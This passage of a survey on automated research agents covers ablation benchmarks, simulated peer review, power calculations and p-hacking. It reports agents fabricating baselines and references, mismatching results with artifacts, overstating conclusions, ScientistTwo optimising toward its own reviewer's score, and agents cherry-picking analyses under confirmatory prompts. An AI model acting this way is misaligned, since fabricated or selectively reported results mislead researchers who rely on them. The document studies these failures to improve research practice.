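Ten doctoral students tried the author task on one paper each and reached an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the best model on the same papers. The students found more of the ablations (77 percent, compared with 63 percent), but the gap was larger in precision, the share of proposals that match (62 percent, compared with 36 percent). Models tended to propose the maximum of five experiments, often including variations of settings, while the students proposed fewer and more relevant ones. The sample was small, and the students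 picked papers in their own areas.

The answer key can omit ablations that help reveal interactions between components. One paper combined two smoothing techniques for unbalanced data, and Claude proposed testing each alone and both together. This is most of a factorial design, but it matched none of the four ablations on the paper's list. In another case, Llama proposed testing an attack's two modifications separately, which no referee had requested. The judges also match proposals one at a time, so a plan earns no extra credit for covering the right combinations.

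### AbGen

*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. Each example gives a paper's background, method and main results and names one component to ablate, so the model does not have to choose it. The model has to describe the ablation in enough detail for somebody else to run it.

Human experts rated 100 designs from each of 18 models on a 1-to-5 scale for importance, soundness and faithfulness to the paper's setup. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11. Designs by two human experts averaged 4.80, about the same as the published ablations at 4.77, though these figures come from only 20 examples. The gap was widest for faithfulness, at 4.00 against 4.93. Some weak designs contradicted the paper's baseline, tested only part of the component, or left out steps needed to repeat them.

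Short comments from a researcher helped a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 50 words of feedback on each of 20 of its failed designs, soundness rose from 2.0 to 4.6 and faithfulness from 2.1 to 4.2. Some of that rise probably comes from starting with the worst designs, since second attempts would tend to score higher even without feedback. A control group of such attempts would have shown how much of the rise was due to the feedback.

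Model judges were much less useful. GPT-4.1-mini gave every model an average overall score between 4.65 and 4.96, including models that the experts scored below 3.5. It also scored o4-mini's designs almost the same as the human experts' designs. The best of 14 model judges correlated at only 0.31 with the experts' overall scores on individual examples. These results are a reason for caution about SCOPE's ablation scores, which Liu and colleagues also took from a model judge, although with a more detailed rubric.

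Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 and 2025. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and includes tasks on building an ablation table that adds components in order and on finding missing ablation configurations. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 68.3 percent of the 82 tasks, but most of them do not involve ablations.

### Deriving ablations from the code

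Models in these benchmarks plan ablations from text. An agent that has built its own method also has the code, which may differ from the text. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that uses the code indirectly. A coding agent first describes the method it has implemented, and a language model then proposes ablations from that description. The system separates tests of components from tests of settings, which should help prevent changes of settings from being presented as ablations. However, the description includes only what the agent thought worth mentioning, so the proposed ablations may miss parts of the code.

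In *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist starts each project with an initial program and an evaluation program that scores any variant of it. Several workers then try to improve the program in parallel. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis with a plan and a rubric, and another agent implements and tests it. The system then selects the best correct program from all the workers.

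A new variant can become a worker's best program by scoring higher even if it fails the rubric for its hypothesis. The selected program may therefore contain changes that raised the score for reasons nobody has tested. The ablation phase deals with this in four steps:

1. An agent compares the code of the initial and selected programs, and proposes baselines and ablations with a hypothesis for each. Every ablation has to isolate something that the selected program introduced.
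2. A separate agent rejects proposals that are irrelevant, impractical or change more than one thing.
3. An agent implements each remaining ablation in its own workspace by editing the selected program.
4. The system scores the result alongside the unchanged initial and selected programs, with several seeds if the budget allows.

Comparing the code can reveal changes that a description would omit. If the agent in the running example had also raised the number of retrieved documents from five to ten while debugging, the code would show it, and the plan could include it as a third component to test.

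The filter allows only ablations of a single change, which makes each result easier to interpret but excludes the paired ablations that would show which changes interact. The system also runs the initial and selected programs, so an agent can still look for signs of interaction by comparing the sum of the losses from the single ablations with the total gain.

One of the system's own projects shows the limits of adding components in order. It improved a method that turns a long document into small updates to a language model's weights, one for each chunk of text. The old way of merging these updates made the model confuse facts from different chunks, and variants that merged them without regard to the question got at most 51.7 percent of answers right. Weighting the updates by their relevance to the question raised accuracy to 90.8 percent, and two changes to the handling of the text then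 raised it to 98.0 percent. The weighting clearly matters. The two later changes could add at most 9.2 points, so their small gain is weak evidence of how much they would help alone.

In another project, the importance of a component depended on the dataset. The system was extending a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual training algorithm. Widening a function inside the network was critical for recognising handwritten digits, while centring the error signals mattered much more for small photographs. An ablation on either dataset alone would have been misleading. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the resulting paper as a talk, but people had chosen the direction, checked the results and edited the text.

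Lange and colleagues also ran 70 fully automated projects with different models and tools. A model reviewer scored each finished paper as a whole, so the scores don't measure the quality of the ablations.

### Ablation by editing a repository

*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automated ablations of other people's published code. Its agent works on models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter its genes. The agent first gets the original code running and reproduces the baseline, then edits the code to disable or change a component. It keeps every edit in a separate working copy so that experiments can't interfere with each other.

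The agent can't run every possible ablation, so it treats the choice as a bandit problem, a standard way to divide a limited number of trials among options with unknown rewards. The options are families of ablation hypotheses. The reward for each experiment is the size of the change in performance minus a penalty for computing time. The agent favours families with high average rewards and gives a bonus to those it has tried less often.

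On three repositories, the agent completed 88.9 percent of the work from reproduction to ablation, compared with 59.0 percent for six human experts, who had two hours per task and at most five debugging attempts. The agent also identified 14 of the 15 key components (93.3 percent), defined as the five most important in each repository. When Xia and colleagues replaced the bandit with random choice, the agent completed almost as many tasks but identified only 53.3 percent of these components, so running ablations reliably is evidently a different skill from choosing informative ones.

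The answer key for importance came from a consensus of experts, who defined a component's importance as the loss from removing it alone. Under this definition, two components that can substitute for each other would both look unimportant. The ranking also depends on the metric. In one repository, disabling part of the network that processes gene alterations raised the squared error by 89.7 percent but lowered the correlation between predicted and true gene activity by only 0.012. An agent that had planned to report only one of these metrics would have called the component essential or nearly irrelevant, depending on which metric it chose.

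## Anticipating what reviewers will object to

An ablation shows which parts of a system matter, but a critical reader can still dispute what the agent concludes from it. Referees usually raise such objections after the researchers have written the paper, when a missing experiment is hard to add. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the reply to the referees decides roughly one in five borderline submissions at major venues. An agent can anticipate many of these objections while it is still planning.

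### From an objection to an experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every claim the paper will make, including any explanation of why the method works and any suggestion that it would work elsewhere.
2. For each claim, write down the objection that would do the most damage if it were right.
3. Find an experiment that would come out differently if the objection were right, and decide in advance which result would concede the point.
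4. Rank the objections by the damage they threaten, and then by the cost of answering them.
5. Where no affordable experiment exists, narrow the claim until the objection no longer applies.

In the running example, the agent claims that the new system answers factual questions better than the original with the same resources, and that component A helps because the search finds documents it used to miss. Three objections apply (the figures are invented, as before):

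| Objection | What it would undo | Experiment | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The language model also reads the rewritten question, which may simply be clearer | The explanation of how A works | Search with the rewritten question, but show the language model only the original one | 3,300 model calls |
| A stronger language model would not need the help | The system's value to anyone with a newer model | Tune and compare both systems with a newer model | 80,300 model calls |
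| The benchmark contains only general-knowledge questions | The claim about factual questions in other fields | Write 500 medical questions and find the document that answers each | 83 hours of a doctor's time |

The agent should start with the objection about wording, because it would invalidate the agent's explanation if true and testing it takes only one more pass over the test questions. The plan already measures whether the search finds the right document more often, but the search could improve even if the gain in accuracy came from the clearer question. The objection fails if accuracy on the extra pass stays within a point of 76. A drop to 73 would mean that half of the six-point gain came from the wording, and the agent would have to change its explanation.

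Testing a newer model takes far more calls, mainly because the agent has to try ten settings for each system again. Reusing the old settings would take only 7,300 calls, but a small gain might then mean only that the settings were wrong for the newer model. Suppose the agent runs the full test, and the strengthened original scores 85 and the new system 86. The one-point gap is below the agent's two-point minimum, so it has to concede the objection and limit its claim to the older model.

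The agent can't afford the doctor, so it also limits the claim to general-knowledge questions. It has to do this in the title and abstract too. If it still promises better answers to "factual questions" in the abstract, a sentence about limitations near the end doesn't narrow the claim.

It would be a mistake for an agent to rank objections only by how little work they take to answer. Many objections, such as a request for a second metric, take little work and don't threaten the paper's conclusions, and an agent could use its whole budget on them.

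*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language called Lara for tracking disputes over research claims. Researchers record the evidence for each claim, the criticisms and the replies, and a program works out which claims still stand. In the paper's example, researchers respond to criticisms of their work on pruning a language model. They successfully defend a claim about benchmark performance, concede one about measurement, and provide new support for one about an ablation.

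### How well models find weaknesses

An agent could get its objections from a simulated reviewer, like the one that scores papers in The AI Scientist. In AblationBench, models found at most about a third of the missing ablations that referees had asked for. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of weaknesses.

Researchers created 1,000 examples by planting weaknesses in 500 papers on language processing from spring 2024. Human experts chose which of eleven types of weakness suited each paper, and GPT-4o edited the text, for instance by deleting an ablation or an important baseline. The researchers then told each model which aspect of the paper to examine, such as the experimental design. A model succeeded if it named the right type of weakness in one of its top three criticisms.

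GPT-4o succeeded on 52 percent of the examples, humans on 86 percent, and a team of agents built on the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 68 percent. Supplying related papers raised GPT-4o to 64 percent and the team of agents to 78 percent, but the other three models gained only one to four points. Reading probably helps because a reviewer can't notice that a baseline is missing without knowing it exists.

These scores are generous because a model only had to name the right type of weakness, and three stock complaints about baselines, datasets and ablations would cover most of the types under experimental design. Xu and colleagues also rated how specific and relevant each criticism was, from 0 to 5, with 0 for a miss. GPT-4o averaged 1.34 and humans 3.52. Without the misses, the averages are about 2.6 for GPT-4o and 4.1 for humans. The models date from 2024 and are long out of date.

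GPT-4o's criticisms of 1,000 real ICLR submissions overlapped with the referees' by only 16 percent. That figure is hard to interpret because human referees also disagree with each other. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found limited overlap between their criticisms and calls agreement with humans an imperfect gold standard. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues instead for scoring simulated reviewers by the errors they detect.

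### Judging a plan before it runs

An agent needs criticism most before it has spent its budget. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a sound plan from an unsound one without seeing results. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose referees largely agreed about soundness, which ICLR referees score separately from novelty and presentation. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the findings. The benchmark contains 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

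Twelve models judged every proposal twice. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and a strict prompt told the model to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the share of proposals approved:

| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
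| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 97% | 28% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 11% | 36% |
| Mean of all twelve | 74% | 92% | 20% | 36% |

With the standard prompt, models approved 74 percent of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt cut this to 20 percent, but with it the models also rejected most of the sound ones. On average, the gap between approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models approve fewer proposals but didn't make them better at telling sound from unsound. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and its gap grew from 25 points to 39.

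One objection is that the referees had seen the results, which may have influenced their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Models still approved 65 percent of the proposals these experts considered unsound. Only one expert judged each proposal, so nobody knows how well a second expert would have done. Looking up related work helped a little, but a system that did so still approved 66 percent of the unsound proposals, even with a strict threshold.

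The models did give the method some consideration. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. But it missed subtler faults or gave them too little weight. One proposal claimed that a speech system trained on sound and video would need less computation when it ran on only one of them, but none of the proposal's metrics measured computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out the gap and approved the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover the measurements implicitly.

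Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the example suggests that an agent at this stage should look for an experiment to close each gap a simulated reviewer lists, and ignore the reviewer's overall verdict.

### ScientistTwo

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe a research agent from Google that turns reviews into experiments automatically. It starts from a published paper and tries to beat the paper's method. It proposes ideas, tests them on part of the benchmark and then on all of it, runs ablations and drafts a paper. The review loop then works as follows:

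1. ScholarPeer, a simulated reviewer, lists the draft's weaknesses and scores it from 1 to 10.
2. If the score is below 8, a planning agent turns the criticisms into a set of experiments.
3. A coding agent runs them using the project's existing code.
4. Another agent adds the results to the paper and revises its claims, and ScholarPeer reviews it again.

The loop runs at most twice. Another agent then judges the paper as a whole and can send the method itself back for revision once. The system keeps the revised method only if its results are better.

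Nam and colleagues ran the system on 107 papers from leading conferences, using Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. It beat the published method on 86 of them. The average gain was 25.2 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent, so a few very large gains pulled the average up. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the system picks its best idea using the same benchmark results it reports. Each paper took about two and a half days and cost $3,765.

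The team also had the drafts scored by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a simulated reviewer that played no part in the loop. These are the results for 49 of the papers:

| Version | ScholarPeer score | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Stanford score | Accepted by Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 5.2 | 23 | 5.6 | 24 |
| After one round | 6.9 | 39 | 5.8 | 36 |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 46 | 5.7 | 34 |

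The first round raised both reviewers' scores. The second raised only ScholarPeer's, which suggests that by then the system was mostly adapting to how ScholarPeer scores papers. ScholarPeer scored the final drafts higher than the human papers they started from (7.6 against 6.9), while the Stanford reviewer scored them lower (5.7 against 6.1).

Even the first round's gain is ambiguous, because ScientistTwo changes the text and the evidence together. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which a mostly stylistic rewrite of 60 papers, with no new experiments, raised their scores from AI reviewers. The evaluation lacks a control in which ScientistTwo revises the paper without running experiments. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, so a second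 AI reviewer is a weaker check than a person.

Nine human reviewers also rated 33 of the papers, and their ratings are better evidence than either simulated score. They judged the papers equal overall to accepted papers by people, somewhat better on experiments and ablations, and very slightly worse on the soundness of the method.

In one of its replies, the system chose the right experiment but drew too strong a conclusion from it. It had developed a method that helps a particular model make predictions from tables of data, and the reviewer asked whether the method would help other models too. The agent tried it with a second model on 50 datasets, with five seeds each. The method improved results on nine datasets, worsened them on five, and made no real difference on 36. If the method were equally likely to help or hurt on each of the 14 datasets where it made a difference, it would help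 on nine or more about 21 percent of the time. The agent acknowledged in its report that the benefit was uneven but concluded that the gains "are real and backbone-transferable", meaning that they carry over to other models. It should have limited the claim to the first model.

Nam and colleagues also audited papers and code for four kinds of fault. Without the system's repair agents, all 50 audited projects reproduced their reported scores, but one broke the rules of its task, 11 papers described a method that differed from the code, and 19 of 1,840 references failed the check for invented citations. The repair agents discard solutions that break the rules, correct the references and rewrite the description to match the code. After they ran, the audit found no faults in the remaining 49 projects.

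This is a real improvement, although the repair agents look for the same faults that the audit counts. The audit also does little to show whether a comparison is fair, because a system that beats a badly tuned baseline will reproduce its score every time.

### What a manuscript can hide

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript has to take the experiments on trust. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In its test, ResearchArena, three coding agents each did research in 13 areas of computer science, three times per area, for a total of 117 papers. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running K2.5. They got short written guidelines but little other help.

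The Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored the manuscripts alone. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the averages for 100 human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and 100 that it had accepted (5.59). This result is not very impressive, because the reviewer's averages for the two human groups were only 0.25 points apart, while human referees had put the same groups 1.52 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues also read each review to decide whether it amounted to an acceptance. The reviewer accepted 76 percent of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52 percent of those ICLR had rejected. At a conference that accepts 32 percent of submissions, a favourable verdict would therefore raise a paper's chance of acceptance to only about 41 percent. This also weakens the evidence for ScientistTwo, since the same reviewer accepted 72 percent of its papers, which is between its rates for accepted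 and rejected ICLR papers.

Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its artifacts, meaning the code, logs, data and result files behind it. Finally, two members of the team inspected each paper and its files. The results differed greatly between agents:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Change when reviewers saw the artifacts | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
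| Results or settings that did not match the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Mismatch between plan and execution | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

The second row overstates the effect of the artifacts, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. A better test would have had the same reviewers score each paper with and without the artifacts. The inspections don't have this problem, because whether a number in a paper matches the results file doesn't depend on the reviewer. Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run. When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Codex scored half a point below Claude Code, although its papers were far more faithful to what it had done. That gap almost disappeared when reviewers could also see the artifacts.

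Half of the papers were underpowered, meaning their experiments were too small to detect the effect reliably. They typically used a single small dataset, one model size or one seed. In about a quarter of the papers, the agent left out something it had planned, such as a baseline or an ablation. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and had the highest rates of both faults. Codex planned the fewest and often described its papers as pilot studies, which was honest, but the evidence was still weak. Giving Codex eight faster processors did not raise its scores.

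The planning guideline included good advice to ask whether an improvement could come from more parameters, data or compute, and to tune baselines as carefully as the new method. This evidently did not ensure that the agents ran the right experiments. The guideline's advice on seeds, however, was poor. It called for the same fixed seed for every method and did not require repeat runs with other seeds, although the inspectors treated a single seed as a sign of an underpowered study. Some of the failures may therefore come from the instructions.

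Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The papers cost about $9 each, compared with $3,765 for ScientistTwo, and used older models, so the result doesn't show what a well-funded system can do now. But it does show that a good score for the manuscript is weak evidence that the experiments are good.

### Satisfying a reviewer and testing a claim

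There is still a good case for simulated review. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with human referees' comments about as much as two humans' comments did with each other. It also cites a randomised study at ICLR 2025, in which feedback from a language model made human reviews more informative. *AI for Auto-Research* lists a system called ReviewerToo, which was 81.8 percent accurate at predicting whether papers would be accepted, compared with 83.9 percent for humans.

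The reliability of AI reviews depends heavily on the model and its instructions. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, models from the Llama and Qwen families gave nearly the same score to every paper and could not separate accepted from rejected ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) cites evidence that a conference's official guidelines can bring a model's judgments closer to those of human referees, while rigid scoring rubrics may move them further away.

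A simulated reviewer can be a useful source of objections even if it isn't very reliable, because an experiment can settle each one. A mistaken objection leads to an unnecessary run, but a correct one may save the paper. The reviewer's score can't be checked this way, and an agent trying to raise it can rewrite the introduction, add a caveat in place of an experiment, or test the system on three more datasets where it expects to win. In the running example, those datasets might well impress a reviewer, but they wouldn't show whether component A works by improving the search or by making the question clearer.

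*RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a model trained to write persuasive replies to referees. Human judges scored its replies on attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, giving them about 9.6 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for OpenAI's o3. None of those criteria covers whether the reply is true or whether anyone ran the experiment it needed. *Beyond Imitation* also found that simulated reviewers, including its own, often failed to resist deliberate manipulation. Using review scores as a training reward would give agents a further incentive to find such weaknesses.

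When a critic's job is to check the explanation, a higher score is not enough for a method to be accepted. For one paper, on medical time series, ScientistTwo found a method that beat the original on five of six metrics. The agent that examines ablations traced the gain to two general training techniques unrelated to the proposed mechanism, and rejected the method. The paper is therefore one of the 21 that ScientistTwo did not improve.

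## How many runs are enough, and what selection does to results

Even a well-chosen experiment is inconclusive if the agent runs it too few times. Suppose the agent in the running example has raised the number of retrieved documents from five to ten and wants to know whether the change matters. It sets the number back to five and runs the system once, and the score falls from 76 to 75.5. But scores for the same version vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. (These figures are invented too.) With that much variation, two runs of the same system differ by at least half a point about two times in three.

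### Calculating the number of runs

A standard approximation gives the number of runs, n, that each version needs:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest effect the agent wants to detect. The formula comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages of n runs, which is s√(2/n). By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5 percent of the time when the versions are equally good. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because the measured difference varies around the true one. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it, called the experiment's power, rises to 80 percent.

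With s at 0.8, a half-point effect needs about 41 runs of each version. The six-point headline gain needs less than one by the formula, but the agent should still do a handful, because it can't estimate s from a single run and the approximation is too optimistic for very small samples. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, so the small effects in an ablation table usually need far more runs than the main result. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains this kind of calculation for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error.

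With only five runs of each version, the agent has about a 17 percent chance of detecting the half-point effect. The measured difference has to be at least one point, twice the true value, to pass the test. An underpowered ablation therefore misses most small effects and exaggerates those it finds.

An agent with too few runs may be tempted to report that a change makes no difference. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of results and varied the instructions. One summary described a study too small to tell a weak effect from none. With a neutral request, the model misreported this study in 1 of 30 responses. When instructed to search hard for signs of a meaningful result, it misreported the study in all 30, mostly by claiming a credible finding of no effect. A model judge scored the responses. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical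 Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the correct procedure for claiming no effect. The researcher decides beforehand how large a difference would be too small to matter, then shows that the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies within that margin.

### Pairing runs and adding questions

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If the agent is training neural networks, it can train both versions with the same seed and analyse the difference within each pair. Detecting a half-point effect takes 41 runs of each version without pairing, but only 21 pairs if the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 9 pairs if the correlation is 0.8.

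For paired runs, the formula drops its factor of 2, and s becomes the standard deviation of the differences. An agent that drops the 2 but keeps the standard deviation of single runs will plan 21 pairs even if pairing has not reduced the noise in the comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar mistake that halves the calculated sample size and is easy to make with three of five common tools and references. Krishnamachari advises running a pilot with about ten seeds and measuring the spread of the differences directly.

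A shared seed would not help much in the running example, because the two versions send the language model different text and its random choices soon diverge. The agent should instead pair results by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating runs averages out only the first. Comparing two systems on the same questions reduces the second, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

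An agent that runs each system once on the 1,000 test questions and ignores the pairing gets a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 9.9 points for the six-point gain. If the new system corrects 100 of the original's wrong answers and gets wrong 40 that the original got right, using the paired differences narrows the interval to 3.7 to 8.3 points without any more runs. Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two typical models must differ by 11 points to pass the significance test without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 if the researcher also averages over repeated answers.

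Adding test questions can also reduce the number of runs needed. If the variation between runs comes entirely from the model's changing answers, four times as many questions cut the standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.4, and the agent needs 11 runs instead of 41. This doesn't save model calls, since 11 runs of 4,000 questions produce slightly more answers than 41 runs of 1,000. It does save money when each run has a large fixed cost, such as training a network, although more questions don't reduce the variation from training itself. The extra questions also give better evidence that a change helps on questions outside the test, since 41 runs on the same 1,000 questions mainly show that it helps on those 1,000.

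All of this assumes the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Similar errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which typical evaluations of language models reported standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

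### The best of twenty

The power calculation also assumes that the agent chose the two versions before seeing any scores. Agents more often try many versions and keep the best one. Suppose the agent writes 20 variants of the instructions for component A, each with a true score of 76, and runs each once. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.5 points. On average, the agent would therefore report a score of 77.5, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from selecting the highest score.

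| Equally good variants | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | In points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.6 |

The agent can remove the illusion by running the winner again with new seeds. The new runs are independent of the luck that made the agent pick this variant, so their expected score is 76. The agent should report the average of only the new runs, because including the original 77.5 would bias it upward. If the winner really is better than the others, the new runs will show by how much.

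New seeds don't remove every kind of luck. A variant may happen to suit these particular questions, and it will then keep its lead in every rerun. Only a fresh test set removes that advantage, and it works only once, because if the agent goes back to editing after seeing the new score, those questions become development questions.

Human researchers face the same problem, but their time limits how much they can try. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), an agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset in about 15 minutes, for $1.68. The best score rises slowly with the number of attempts, as the table shows, but false positives accumulate quickly. If an agent makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good versions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant, and with 200 comparisons it is almost certain.

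The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. For 200 comparisons, this raises the number of runs needed per version from 41 to 104. It also requires counting every attempt, and an agent may no longer have the early ones in its context when it writes the paper. Testing only the winning version, with new runs on new questions, takes less compute and doesn't require a count.

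### Agents asked to support a hypothesis

Researchers can also select among analyses of the same data. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result, then reporting only that one. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) tested how easily a prompt can push agents towards a favoured conclusion.

The study used a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already investigated with the same survey data, which was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each tackled the question 20 times under each of three prompts. In every run, the agent wrote a plan before analysing the data, carried it out, and concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, did not support it, or could not test it. The default prompt was neutral. The biased prompt told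 the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

The biased prompt changed which methods the agents used but had no detectable effect on their average estimates or their verdicts. The confirmatory prompt had a much larger effect on one agent:

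| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, default | Codex, confirmatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates significantly negative (for the hypothesis) | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Estimates significantly positive (against it) | 3.8% | not given here | 15.8% | 5.0% |
| Runs that concluded "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed between the two prompts, even though its estimates barely changed and the confidence intervals overlap. In one run, the agent said afterwards that 16 of 18 effects pointing in the right direction counted as support.

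For Codex, the share of significant positive results fell by two thirds. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt did not steer Codex's choice of methods. But positive results count against the hypothesis, so a steered agent would produce fewer of them. The intervals also overlap, so the drop could be due to chance.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal to plans that lacked a decision rule, a statement of which results would count as support. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, compared with 9 under the default prompt. Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A written rule gives little protection unless somebody checks that the conclusion follows it. Of the 20 confirmatory runs, 18 ended in support, so at least six of the eight with a rule did. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the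 plan, compared with 10 under the default prompt.

The confirmatory prompt asked for selective results, so the study doesn't show that Claude Code would cherry-pick unprompted. Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief can be enough to shift the estimates agents report. They gave agents running Sonnet 4.6 the same immigration question and told each one only which side it believed. The gap between the two sides' estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

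The most likely reason for the different results is the procedure, although the models differed too. Miao's agents saw their results after each of ten rounds, decided what to try next, and then picked one of 100 analyses to report. The two sides started out almost identical and diverged over the rounds. Alizadeh's agents had to commit to a plan first, and the study averaged all of their estimates. Reviewers would not easily have caught the selection. When a panel of human experts checked the analyses, most of the panel found no major error in 78 percent of them. Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the whole range of defensible analyses, which agents can generate for about $100 per question.

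### Preregistering for the next model

The traditional defence against p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and analysis before seeing the data. This works in a clinical trial because the patients have not yet been treated, so nobody can try out analyses on their results. A computational experiment usually has no such barrier, so an agent can run it fifty times, find a version that works, register that version, and run it once more. The timestamp on the registered plan would be genuine, but it would not show that the agent had chosen the analysis before seeing results.

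*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking in studies that use a language model to label or generate data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, statistical tests, rules for discarding invalid answers, and criteria for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released after registration counts, because nobody could have tuned the procedure to that model.

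The team tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, models read a person's food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a hack when a model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

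Seventeen of 23 hacks on the reviews failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diaries. The team also preregistered its own experiment in March 2026. Seven hacks had worked on the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after registration.

The 53 percent threshold for the diaries was low, however. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model guessing at random would reach it almost a third of the time. Thomas and colleagues put the usual significance threshold at 59 percent, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59 percent. So most were small fluctuations, unlikely to recur in any new test. Across all models and settings, 24 percent of the diary results counted as hacks, and 27 percent of hacks carried over to the next model. Choosing a setting because it had worked before therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage, which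 is what the protocol is meant to achieve. But the experiment provides little evidence about strong hacks, such as a prompt that pushes every model towards the same answer.

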